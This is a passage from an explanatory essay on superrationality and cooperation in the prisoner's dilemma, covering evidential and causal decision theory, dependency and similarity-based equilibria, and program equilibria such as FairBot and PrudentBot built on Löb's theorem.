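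### The causal decision theorist's reply

Causal decision theorists can accept this arithmetic and still defect. Lewis says that he would defect however alike the two players were, and however certain they were of deciding alike. On the causal calculation, defecting is always worth 1 + *q* more than cooperating, where *q* is the probability that the other player cooperates. This difference doesn't depend on the match probability *p*, so no value of *p* justifies cooperating. Kundu and colleagues concede that, even under their own theory, someone who regards similarity as mere correlation will defect however similar the players are.

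Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, makes this reply concrete. He imagines embezzlers paired at random from a single population, each of whom can cooperate with a partner or defect. The cooperators do worse on average than the defectors. They can do better only if there are several groups with different rates of cooperation and people are paired within their own group.

Take two groups of equal size and the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

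| | Share who cooperate | Cooperators' average payoff | Defectors' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 |
| Group B | 10% | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| Both groups together | 50% | 2.46 | 1.72 |

Cooperators do better overall, but only because most of them are in Group A. Within each group, defectors do better. A player who doesn't know her group will make the same choice as her partner 82 percent of the time, which is well above 5/7, so under evidential decision theory she should cooperate. But if she learned which group she was in, her choice would no longer be evidence about her partner's, and she should defect. Causal decision theorists can fairly ask why she should cooperate now, when she knows that she would defect on learning her group, whichever it was. As Neal points out, cooperating doesn't put her in the better group.

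Oesterheld accepts that the correlation depends on ignorance, and gives an example. You are about to post a card with a C on it when a postal worker whose predictions are almost always right tells you that eighteen of the nineteen others will defect. Your choice is now very weak evidence about theirs, so you change it to a D. You would also switch if the worker said that all the others would cooperate. If every player gets a tip like this, they all defect and end up poorer than if the worker had said nothing.

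Oesterheld's answer is to act as you would have committed to act before hearing the news. He also thinks that correlation between similar decision-makers differs in kind from correlation due to a shared background. If two people run the same decision procedure and one cooperates, it follows logically that the other does too. Hofstadter had this kind of correlation in mind when he compared the players to schoolchildren doing the same division problem.

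Neal doubts that ordinary players are related in this way. In his example, Sue's choice is evidence about Alice's only because both belong to the same type, and it is equally good evidence about any other embezzler of that type. His argument from the two groups is therefore a strong objection to cooperating with someone who merely has a similar background. It is a weaker objection to cooperating with a copy, because you could not discover a group membership that determines the copy's choice without also determining yours.

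The thresholds can't settle this dispute, because calculating them requires assuming that correlation is a reason to act. Under that assumption, cooperating remains the best choice despite a small, fixed doubt, and the thresholds show how large that doubt can be. Below the threshold, as Lewis notes, both schools recommend defecting.

### Where the match probability comes from

So far *p* has been taken as given, but Neal also models how a player might arrive at it. The player doesn't know what share of people like her cooperate, and treats her own choice as a sample of one. She raises her estimate of that share if she cooperates and lowers it if she defects.

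Suppose she knows nothing about the share of people who cooperate and treats every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Updating on her own choice, she estimates that share at 2/3 if she cooperates and 1/3 if she defects. Either way, the probability that the other player's choice matches hers is 2/3, slightly less than the 5/7 she needs. The expected payoff is 2 for cooperating and 2.33 for defecting, so even an evidential decision theorist should defect.

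With Neal's payoffs, which are the same as Lewis's, a player who is completely ignorant of what others will do has more than enough correlation to cooperate. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating until she has the equivalent of 1,000 observations of other people, split evenly between cooperators and defectors. In Hofstadter's game she needs to know only a little more. Suppose she thinks there is some chance that everyone like her will choose alike, with cooperation and defection equally likely, and otherwise still regards every share of cooperators as equally likely. Her match probability passes 5/7 once that chance is above 1 in 7. Hofstadter's claim that reason dictates a single answer to everybody would raise that chance to 100%, far more than she needs.

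Experience can weaken the correlation. If the ignorant player learns how Hofstadter's twenty friends chose and sees herself as one more person of the same sort, she puts the chance that the other player cooperates at about 35 percent if she cooperates and 30 percent if she defects. Her expected payoff is then 1.04 for cooperating and 2.22 for defecting.

Oesterheld made a similar point in replying to orthonormal under gwern's post. orthonormal thought that defecting was right in 1983, but might be persuaded to cooperate with a group of LessWrong veterans today. Oesterheld argued the reverse. Someone who came up with the superrational argument in 1983 had only her own reasoning to tell her how others would respond, so her choice was strong evidence about theirs. Someone who has since read surveys and experiments learns much less from her own choice. Both could be right, because orthonormal's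 point is that the block has probably grown, which would raise *p*, and Oesterheld's is that each member now has less need to consult her own decision to predict the others, which would lower it.

*p* may also depend on the other player's doubts about you. She will cooperate only if her own estimate is above the threshold, so if you suspect that she is unsure of you, you have a reason to lower *p*, and she can reason the same way. Suppose *p* starts at 1 and each round of this reasoning lowers it by 1 percent of its current value. It would still be above the threshold of 5/7 after 33 rounds, but below it after 34.

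The margin of 2 in 7 protects cooperation if the players' doubt stays constant, but can only delay the effect if the doubt keeps growing. The calculation takes *p* as an input, so it can't determine which kind of doubt the players will have. Showing that *p* stays constant would require a model of how the players form their beliefs about each other.

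## Building the correlation into an equilibrium concept

The calculations so far find the best act for one player at a time. To show that cooperation is an equilibrium, a theorist has to show that each player's act is best given her beliefs about the other, and that those beliefs are correct. Mutual cooperation can't be a Nash equilibrium, because that concept holds the other player's choice fixed, and each player then does better by defecting. Several theorists have kept the requirement that nobody gains by switching to another act, but revised what a player expects the other to do if she switches.

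### Players who match perfectly

In the payoff table of a symmetric game, the outcomes in which everyone acts alike lie on the diagonal. In *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, Fourny (2017) defines a Hofstadter equilibrium as a diagonal outcome that gives each player at least as high a payoff as every other diagonal outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual cooperation qualifies.

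Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, use the same definition and prove that every symmetric game with finitely many acts has such an outcome. They also let players randomise, which helps in a game that Hofstadter called the Platonia dilemma. A million dollars goes to whoever sends in a letter, but only if exactly one person does. If everyone sends a letter, or no one does, nobody wins. The best shared strategy for *n* players is for each to send a letter with probability 1/*n*. With twenty players, each player's expected winnings are about $18,900.

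Matching can also leave players worse off. Suppose two players get 1 each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. The best superrational players can do is toss separate coins, which gives them an average of 0.5 each, while a Nash equilibrium in which they reliably choose differently gives them 1 each.

The definition gives no reason why a player would consider only the diagonal. To supply one, Tohmé and Viglizzo use "types", a standard device in game theory. A player's type describes her beliefs about the other players' acts and types. Tohmé and Viglizzo look for types whose beliefs restrict the choices a player can conceive of, so that she ends up at the superrational outcome. Even then, the players need a single best act, because if two acts tie, players may choose different ones.

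*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends the idea to asymmetric games, where "the same act" may have no meaning. Fourny assumes that the players are rational and predict one another correctly in every possible world, including worlds where they choose differently. His perfectly transparent equilibrium is what remains after repeatedly eliminating every outcome that gives some player less than she could guarantee herself.

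In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting. That rules out both outcomes with a lone cooperator, who gets 0. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are left, so a player who cooperates is now sure of 3, and this rules out mutual defection. The first round of elimination thus establishes that the players make the same choice, which Hofstadter assumed.

One of Fourny's asymmetric examples works the same way. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

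| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player can guarantee herself 5 by choosing Bottom, and the column player can guarantee himself 3 by choosing Right. Only Top-Left, Bottom-Centre and Bottom-Right give both players at least that much. Among these outcomes, Top guarantees the row player 6 and Left guarantees the column player 8, so only Top-Left remains. Both players prefer it to the Nash equilibrium, Bottom-Right, which gives them 5 and 6 respectively.

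Some games have no perfectly transparent equilibrium. Fourny proves that a game with no tied payoffs has at most one, and that if it exists, no other outcome is better for both players.

We can't use these concepts to work out what happens when the match is slightly less than perfect. Fourny uses only the ranking of the payoffs, not their size. If mutual defectors got 2.90 instead of 1, cooperation would still be the equilibrium, although an evidential decision theorist would need a match probability of 98 percent instead of 71 to cooperate. A player can't weigh a 1 percent risk of a mismatch without knowing how much she would lose by it. Tohmé and Viglizzo use the size of the payoffs when players randomise, but they compare only strategies that everyone adopts together.

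Assuming nothing about the correlation doesn't help either. Fourny discusses a test by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, who allow the other player's choice to vary with yours in any way. They reject an act only if its best payoff is lower than the worst payoff of some other act. Both acts pass, because cooperating's best payoff (3) is higher than defecting's worst (1), and defecting's best (5) is higher than cooperating's worst (0).

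### Spohn's dependency equilibrium

*Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) allows the players' choices to be correlated to any degree. Spohn, a philosopher, had the idea 24 years earlier but put it aside because it seemed "of doubtful sense".

The definition starts with a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to each combination of acts. From this you can work out how likely the other player is to cooperate if you cooperate or if you defect, and so your expected payoff conditional on each act. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every act a player takes with positive probability has the highest conditional expected payoff available to that player. The probabilities represent what the players believe about one another, not any randomizing they do.

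Game theorists already had a concept that allows for dependence, the correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of acts at random and tells each player only her own part. The draw is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. If the mediator always draws mutual cooperation, a player told to cooperate knows that the other player has been told the same, so she can defect and collect 5. Mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. When Spohn's player considers defecting, by contrast, she also changes her estimate of what the other player will do.

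This runs into a problem if both players are certain to cooperate. The probability that the other cooperates given that I defect is then undefined, because calculating it means dividing by the probability that I defect, which is zero. Spohn avoids this by taking a sequence of distributions that give every outcome a positive probability and approach certain cooperation, then comparing the expected payoffs in the limit.

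Let *d* be the limiting probability that the other player cooperates given that you defect. Defecting is then worth 5*d* + (1 − *d*), or 1 + 4*d*. Cooperating is worth 3, since the other player is all but certain to cooperate if you do. Mutual cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium if

1 + 4*d* ≤ 3

which means that *d* must be at most 1/2. If you defected, the other player would have to cooperate no more than half the time.

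Whether this holds depends on how the players expect their lapses to be related. If they expect to lapse independently, a player who finds herself defecting still expects the other to cooperate, so *d* is 1 and defecting is worth 5. If they expect to lapse only together, *d* is 0 and defecting is worth 1. In between, cooperation passes if a joint lapse is at least as likely as a lapse by a given player alone. But Spohn requires only that some suitable sequence exist, so mutual cooperation counts as an equilibrium whatever lapses real players expect.

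Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus show how to state the missing belief explicitly in *Dependency Equilibria*, a later paper with the same main title as Spohn's. They use a ranked list of distributions. When something happens that the higher distributions rule out, a player turns to the next one down. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first distribution could make cooperation certain, and the second would describe what to believe after a defection.

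Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, as is every Nash equilibrium. If both players are certain to defect, defecting is worth 1, and cooperating is worth 3 times the probability that the other player would cooperate too. Defecting is therefore at least as good as cooperating if that probability is at most 1/3.

A continuous family of equilibria lies between these two. In each, both players cooperate with the same probability *x* between 0 and 1, so cooperating and defecting must have the same expected payoff. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this means the other player must cooperate with probability (1 + 3*x*)/(3 + *x*) if you cooperate and 2*x*/(3 + *x*) if you defect.

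| Probability that each player cooperates | The other cooperates if you do | The other cooperates if you defect | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 54% | 15% | 1.62 |
| 50% | 71% | 29% | 2.14 |
| 75% | 87% | 40% | 2.60 |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 3.00 |

In the top and bottom rows, the probability for the act nobody takes is the highest allowed. The middle row is the break-even point from the earlier calculation, where the choices match 5/7 of the time whichever act you pick.

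The difference between the two conditional probabilities, (1 + *x*)/(3 + *x*), measures how strongly the choices are tied. It rises from 1/3 to 1/2 down the table. If we knew the strength of the tie and assumed that an untied player cooperates as often as everyone else, we could find a single symmetric equilibrium. With a tie of 0.4, for instance, the players would cooperate a third of the time. With a tie below 1/3 they would always defect, and with one above 1/2 they would always cooperate. Spohn doesn't specify the strength of the tie, so all of these outcomes are equilibria.

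### Too many equilibria

Spohn and colleagues prove that in a dependency equilibrium, no player can expect less than she could guarantee herself, which is a payoff of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. They also prove that any outcome that gives every player at least as much as some dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium.

Spohn's earlier proof is easy to follow for an outcome at least as good as a Nash equilibrium. The players almost always choose the good outcome and otherwise fall back on the Nash equilibrium, with the chance of falling back shrinking towards zero. A player who considers any other act must conclude that both players have fallen back, and so expects no more than the Nash equilibrium gives. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is the case where the players defect only together.

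Spohn and his co-authors take their result to mean that individually rational players can always reach the outcome that is best for the group. But they can reach bad outcomes too. In a game called Hi-Lo, two players get 2 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. If each is convinced that the other will always do the opposite of what she does, she expects nothing from either option and has no reason to switch, so the two are in a dependency equilibrium with a payoff of 0. The prisoner's dilemma also has equilibria in which a likely cooperator faces a likely defector, though the cooperator's expected payoff can't fall below 1.

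The players can't choose among these equilibria just by knowing that they are all rational. Spohn and colleagues show that if the players know one another to be rational, and know that they all hold the same joint distribution, then that distribution is a dependency equilibrium, but this result doesn't determine which one it is.

One could add a rule that rational players never choose an equilibrium when another would be better for everyone. The theory would then require cooperation instead of merely permitting it. Spohn and his co-authors mention this rule but leave the problem of selection to others, remarking that it looks "still more pressing" than for Nash equilibria. Van Damme and Carlsson objected that a similar rule comes close to assuming that the players are rational as a group, and the same objection could be made here.

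Finding all the equilibria of a larger game is also hard, because it involves solving polynomial equations. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Portakal and Windisch (2024) study the solutions with algebraic geometry and give a condition under which a game has a dependency equilibrium in which no player randomises.

### One number for similarity

Kundu and colleagues replace the free choice of conditional probabilities with a similarity value *b* for each pair of players. They intend their concept to describe how language models reason about similar opponents, and leave open whether an ideally rational agent should reason this way.

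Suppose that everyone in a symmetric game uses the same strategy *s*, which may involve randomising. A player considers switching to another strategy *s*′. She expects each of the others to make the same switch with probability *b*, and to stick to *s* with probability 1 − *b*. The shared strategy is a *b*-similarity equilibrium if no switch would raise any player's expected payoff. With two players, and *u* for a player's expected payoff from her own strategy and the other's, the condition is

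*u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*s*′, *bs*′ + (1 − *b*)*s*) for every *s*′

If *b* is 0, nobody follows a player who switches, and the condition is the same as for a Nash equilibrium. If *b* is 1, everybody follows, and the condition selects the strategy that gives the highest payoff when everyone uses it, which is Hofstadter's solution. Values in between cover players who are similar but not identical, whom Hofstadter left out.

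In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with probability *y*, facing one who cooperates with probability *z*, has an expected payoff of

1 − *y* + 4*z* − *yz*

Now let both players cooperate with probability *x*, and let one of them consider changing to *y*. She expects the other to cooperate with probability *z* = (1 − *b*)*x* + *by*. Raising *y* slightly therefore raises *z* by *b* times as much. Starting from *y* = *x*, her payoff changes at the rate

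4*b* − 1 − (1 + *b*)*x*

If this is positive, she gains by cooperating a little more often, and if it is negative, she gains by cooperating a little less often. She has no reason to move in either direction when

*x* = (4*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*)

Large changes don't help her either. Her payoff is concave in *y* whenever *b* is above zero, so a point where its slope is zero is its maximum.

The formula gives 0 when *b* is 1/4 and 1 when *b* is 2/3. Below 1/4, the rate is negative for every *x*, so the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. Above 2/3, it is positive for every *x*, so the only equilibrium is for both to cooperate.

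| Similarity value *b* | Probability of cooperating | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 1.44 |
| 0.4 | 43% | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2.56 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 2.86 |
| 0.67 or more | 100% | 3.00 |

With these payoffs, the players always cooperate until their similarity falls to 2/3. Below that, the probability of cooperating declines continuously rather than collapsing. Losing one percentage point of similarity lowers it by about 1.8 points just below 2/3, and by about 3.2 points near 1/4, where the decline is steepest. Each value of *b* also has only one symmetric equilibrium, so the problem of selection disappears here.

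### Why small deviations matter

If players had to either cooperate or defect with certainty, full cooperation would survive down to *b* = 1/2, the same threshold as when an untied player always cooperates.

But a player could also defect with a small probability *ε*. The other player then defects with probability *bε* on average, and the change in her expected payoff is

(2 − 3*b*)*ε* − *bε*²

When she defects and the other cooperates, she gains 2, getting 5 instead of 3. When she cooperates and the other defects, she loses 3, getting 0 instead of 3. If these were the only effects, deviating would raise her expected payoff whenever *b* was below 2/3. The last term is there because both may defect at once. Adding the two separate effects would give her a payoff of 2, but she gets only 1 when both defect. With a small *ε*, both rarely defect at once, so this extra loss hardly matters. With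 *ε* equal to 1, it occurs every time the other follows, so the larger deviation stops being beneficial at a lower *b*.

At *b* = 0.6, for example, a player who defected outright would lose 0.4. Her best deviation is to defect one time in six, which gains her less than 0.02. That is enough to rule out full cooperation, and the players settle on cooperating 88 percent of the time. Small deviations also make it easier to leave mutual defection. Switching to certain cooperation raises a player's payoff only if *b* is above 1/3, but cooperating occasionally raises it once *b* is above 1/4.

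These results assume that a player who follows a deviation randomizes independently. If two programs shared a source of random numbers as well as a strategy, a follower would defect exactly when the first player did. Defecting one time in six would then change the first player's expected payoff by a sixth as much as always defecting, so small deviations would have no special advantage. Full cooperation would survive for *b* down to 1/2, and mutual defection for *b* up to 1/3, the same limits as for the strength of the tie in a dependency equilibrium.

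A forum post, *Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, considers only small deviations. Each player estimates how far the others' probabilities move when she shifts her own slightly, and in an entangled equilibrium no player gains from such a shift. The estimate can vary with the strategies being played, so the players' choices might be more strongly correlated when they behave alike than when they don't. The post sketches a proof that such an equilibrium always exists, but its author had not verified it.

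### Close to perfect similarity

Kundu and colleagues also prove a bound that applies to any symmetric game. Let *R* here be the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs, and let all *n* players have the same similarity value. In a *b*-similarity equilibrium, a player's expected payoff falls short of what she would get from the best shared strategy by at most

*R*(1 − *b*^(*n*−1))

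To see why, suppose a player considers switching to the best shared strategy. With probability *b*^(*n*−1), the other *n* − 1 players all follow her and she gets the best shared payoff. Otherwise her payoff falls short of that by at most *R*. If the existing strategy gave her less than the probability-weighted average of these, she would switch, so it wouldn't be an equilibrium.

In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, *R* is 5, so with a similarity of 0.99 the players lose at most 0.05 each. The bound weakens as the group grows, because it is calculated as if everything goes as badly as possible whenever even one person fails to follow. In Hofstadter's game with twenty letters, payoffs ranged from $0 to $95, and a similarity of 0.99 gives a bound of about $16.50. The actual loss is zero, because that game is a sum of two-player games, so full cooperation remains stable for any *b* above 2/3,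 however many people play.

Kundu and colleagues remove the loss entirely for games they call nondegenerate. In these games, one shared strategy is strictly the best, and if all players move slightly away from it together, each loses at least in proportion to the size of the move. They prove that this strategy is the only equilibrium once every similarity value is close enough to 1, even if the values differ between pairs. The prisoner's dilemma meets the condition, because if both players defect with a small probability *ε*, each loses *ε* + *ε*².

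The game of chicken doesn't meet it. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and get −10 each. Two identical drivers should always swerve. But if both go straight with a small probability *ε*, each loses only 10*ε*² on average. For a small enough *ε*, that is less than a driver gains from the chance that the other won't follow, so at any similarity below 1 both have a reason to go straight occasionally. At 0.99, they do so about once in 2,000 games. As brilee feared, the slightest imperfection disturbs the cooperative equilibrium, but it changes the players' behaviour very little.

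In another game, no equilibrium exists if the players are even slightly imperfect copies. Kundu and colleagues construct a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which players get 1 each for a tie, 2 for a win and −2 for a loss. Perfect copies can settle on any one of the three acts. If *b* is below 1, a player can switch to the act that beats the shared one. She wins if the other stays put and ties if the other follows, so her expected payoff is 2 − *b*, which is more than the 1 she gets from a tie. Randomising doesn't help, because players with any similarity would do better to pick one act and count on the other matching it. The bound still holds for every equilibrium, but this game has none unless *b* is exactly 0 or 1.

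Kundu and colleagues prove that a symmetric game with two players and two acts always has an equilibrium if the players agree on *b*.

### When the payoffs produce a sudden collapse

The gradual decline in the prisoner's dilemma happens when the payoffs make Hofstadter's hope, the 2 that a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, greater than the fear, the 1 that she gains by defecting against a defector. The temptation to defect then weakens as cooperation becomes rarer, so the players can settle on a mixture of cooperating and defecting.

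If we change only the payoff of a lone defector, and so the hope, the analysis of two-act games by Kundu and colleagues gives these results:

| A lone defector gets | Hope | Fear | What happens as similarity falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1 | Cooperation starts to decline at once, reaching 92% at *b* = 0.9 and 0% at 0.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Cooperation is complete down to 2/3, then declines to 0% at 1/4 |
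| 4 | 1 | 1 | Cooperation is complete down to 1/3, then gives way to defection |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Cooperation is an equilibrium down to 0.2, and defection is one up to 1/3 |

With a payoff of 6, any reduction in *b* ends full cooperation. With a payoff of 4, full cooperation survives large reductions in *b*, but lowering it from 0.34 to 0.33 takes the players from certain cooperation to certain defection. With a payoff of 3.5, certain cooperation and certain defection are both equilibria when *b* is between 0.2 and 1/3, and the players again have to work out which one to expect. A slight departure from perfect similarity doesn't lead to universal defection in any of these games.

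Similarity can also help players choose between equilibria. In a stag hunt, two hunters get 5 each if both hunt the stag, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium at every similarity value *b*, but both hunting hares is an equilibrium only when *b* is at most 3/5. Above that, a hunter would switch to the stag, because the other is likely enough to switch too.

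The same reasoning applies to Wolf's Dilemma. If all twenty players are pushing the button, a player who switches to refraining gains only if the other nineteen follow her. As in the earlier calculation, switching is worth the risk if *b* is above 0.886, and universal refraining is then the only symmetric equilibrium. Players this similar have an answer to reverberant doubt, though twenty people from the same high school class may not be similar enough.

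Cooperation in a larger group doesn't always require such close similarity. Kundu and colleagues also analyse a public goods game in which each player may put one unit into a common pot, which is multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. With three players, everybody contributes if *b* is above 1/2. The threshold rises to 0.65 with twenty players and never exceeds 2/3, because each person who follows adds to the pot even if others don't, whereas in Wolf's Dilemma one person who doesn't follow is enough to ruin cooperation.

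### Players who disagree about their similarity

All these thresholds take *b* as given, and most assume that both players give it the same value. The definition allows the players to disagree about how similar they are. In the prisoner's dilemma, both will still cooperate if each puts the similarity at 2/3 or more, even if one puts it at 0.99 and the other at 0.7.

But suppose Ann puts it at 0.9 and Bob at 0.5. Ann would raise her probability of cooperating unless it was already 100 percent, and Bob would change his unless it was 67 percent. No shared strategy satisfies both, so they have no *b*-similarity equilibrium. The concept applies only to strategies that everyone shares, so it can't predict what Ann and Bob will do, or whether Ann will stay as confident once she learns of Bob's doubt.

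## Replacing assumed correlation with inspection of the other player

Ann and Bob could settle their disagreement about how similar they are if each could see how the other makes decisions. Game theorists model this by having each player submit a computer program to play for her. Each program reads the other's code before choosing a move. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium of this game, which is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

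Causal decision theorists can cooperate in this game without accepting correlation as a reason to cooperate. They defect in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma because nothing Ann does affects the probability that Bob cooperates. Here, her choice of program does affect it, because Bob's program reads hers and can respond to it.

### A program that cooperates only with copies

The simplest cooperative program, from Howard's early model, compares the other program's text with its own and cooperates only if they match. The economist R. Preston McAfee also described such a program in the 1980s, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot.

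If Bob submits CliqueBot, Ann gets 3 by submitting exactly the same program. If she submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. The same goes for Bob, so unlike in the ordinary game, neither player can gain by deviating alone from mutual cooperation.

But CliqueBot is as fragile as brilee feared. Ann might write "if the programs are the same, cooperate; otherwise defect", while Bob writes "if the programs are different, defect; otherwise cooperate". The two programs follow the same policy, yet they defect against each other. They would also defect if Ann and Bob used different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to be like "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

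The collapse comes from CliqueBot's test for likeness, which counts a difference in wording as a difference in reasoning. Doubt about the other player's program doesn't cause it. Suppose Ann suspects that Bob's version of CliqueBot differs from hers. She gets 1 if it does and 3 if it doesn't. Submitting DefectBot, a program that always defects, would get her 1 in either case, so she has no reason to switch to it, however strong her suspicion.

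A program can pass a looser textual test and still defect. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan, Oesterheld described an early tournament in which many programs checked their opponent's code for particular words. He thought the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

A better test would look at what the other program does. Ann's program could run Bob's and copy its move. But if Bob's program does the same, it runs Ann's program, which runs Bob's again, and neither ever chooses a move.

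### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, rather than running that program. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers, which can express statements about programs by encoding their text as numbers.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because a proof that CooperateBot cooperates is easy to find. It defects against DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot cooperates exists if the axioms are sound. When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so one might expect both searches to fail. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists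 what two FairBots would do. All of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

In fact, the FairBots cooperate. The reason is a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

*If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P.*

Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system can't prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every statement P. This may be surprising, since these implications only state that whatever the system proves is true. For example, let P be the statement that 0 = 1. If the system could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it could prove 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

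Now let Ann and Bob write their own versions of FairBot, with different text. Let A be the statement that Ann's program cooperates with Bob's, and B the statement that Bob's cooperates with Ann's. Barasz and colleagues, who credit the original result to Vladimir Slepnev, reason as follows:

1. Bob's program cooperates if it finds a proof of A. So if A is provable, B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
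2. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable, so by the first step both are true.
3. The first two steps use only the code of the two programs and elementary logic, so Peano arithmetic can carry them out. It can therefore prove that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so both cooperate.

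This answers Hofstadter's worry that his argument was like a sentence asserting its own truth, which can consistently be either true or false. Löb studied a sentence that asserts its own *provability*, and his theorem shows that it is provable. The reasoning between two FairBots is circular in this second way, because each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so the only outcome is mutual cooperation.

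That outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. Oesterheld points out in Filan's interview that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic. If each program defects when it finds a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates, the same argument shows that both defect. A shared expectation can confirm itself through Löb's theorem, but the programmers choose which expectation the programs start from.

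### What FairBot guarantees

Barasz and colleagues prove that two FairBots cooperate even if their source code differs. The programs can be written in different languages or search for proofs from different axioms, so long as their proof systems share enough logic to carry out the argument above. The result extends to a class of programs whose moves depend only on what they can prove about how the opponent behaves towards them and towards certain simpler programs. Unlike CliqueBot, these programs treat any two opponents alike if Peano arithmetic can prove that the opponents always behave alike.

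FairBot is also unexploitable: it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. This again assumes that Peano arithmetic is sound, since otherwise FairBot could cooperate because of a proof that its opponent cooperates when it actually defects. No opponent can therefore earn 5 against FairBot. The most an opponent can earn is 3, through mutual cooperation, so two FairBots are in a program equilibrium.

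Against CooperateBot, however, FairBot gets 3 when it could have gotten 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get the 5. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. Like FairBot, PrudentBot can't be exploited, and it cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots.

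The second proof needs stronger axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To predict this, PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists. Peano arithmetic can't establish that, because an inconsistent system would prove everything and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

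Hofstadter's players each had to choose one letter for all nineteen opponents, so cooperating helped a block only if it had at least eight members. A program like PrudentBot can treat each opponent differently, so a block of two is enough. Suppose two players submit PrudentBot, six submit CooperateBot and twelve submit DefectBot. Each PrudentBot gets 3 from the other, 5 from each CooperateBot and 1 from each DefectBot, for a total of 45, compared with 43 if both had submitted DefectBot.

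Exploiting CooperateBot earns a higher payoff, but whether a program ought to do so is less clear. Barasz and colleagues compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that "chooses" not to mutate into something worse, since nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. Oesterheld replies in the interview that a CooperateBot submitted by a strategic player may be bait. The player might pick at random between CooperateBot, a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, a third that checks how opponents treat the second, and so on. A program that exploits CooperateBot would then lose the player's cooperation whenever she had picked the second program.

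No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write another that cooperates with everything except X. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker standard by which PrudentBot might count as optimal, but found obstacles to each natural candidate.

### Proofs of limited length

A program can't finish searching through infinitely many proofs, so Critch studies a FairBot that examines only proofs of up to *k* characters. Two of these programs defect against each other if *k* is too small for any relevant proof, but Critch proves that they cooperate if *k* is large enough.

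Let *p*(*k*) be the statement that two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate. Critch's version of Löb's theorem assumes a proof that, for every *k*, *p*(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters. If *f* grows fast enough, it follows that *p*(*k*) is provable for every *k* above some threshold. The required growth is modest because the proof has to include the number *k*, which takes only about as many characters as *k* has digits. As *k* increases, the search limit soon exceeds the length of the proof.

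The two programs can cooperate even if their limits on proof length differ. They cooperate if each program allows longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer and both limits are above a common threshold. Critch shows that the threshold exists but doesn't calculate it for any actual proof system.

A FairBot that stops searching too soon defects, and more time to reason can only help it find a proof that the other player will cooperate. In Wolf's Dilemma, by contrast, Hofstadter thought that being a slowpoke might help.

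### Simulating the other player

It may be infeasible to prove what the other program will do if it is a large neural network, whose behaviour is hard to derive from its code. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) returned to running the other program but added a small chance of stopping.

The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with the ε-grounded FairBot's code as input and copies the result. When two of them meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. Each program that started a simulation then copies the result, so both players cooperate. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 2 if ε is 1/3 and 99 if ε is 1 percent.

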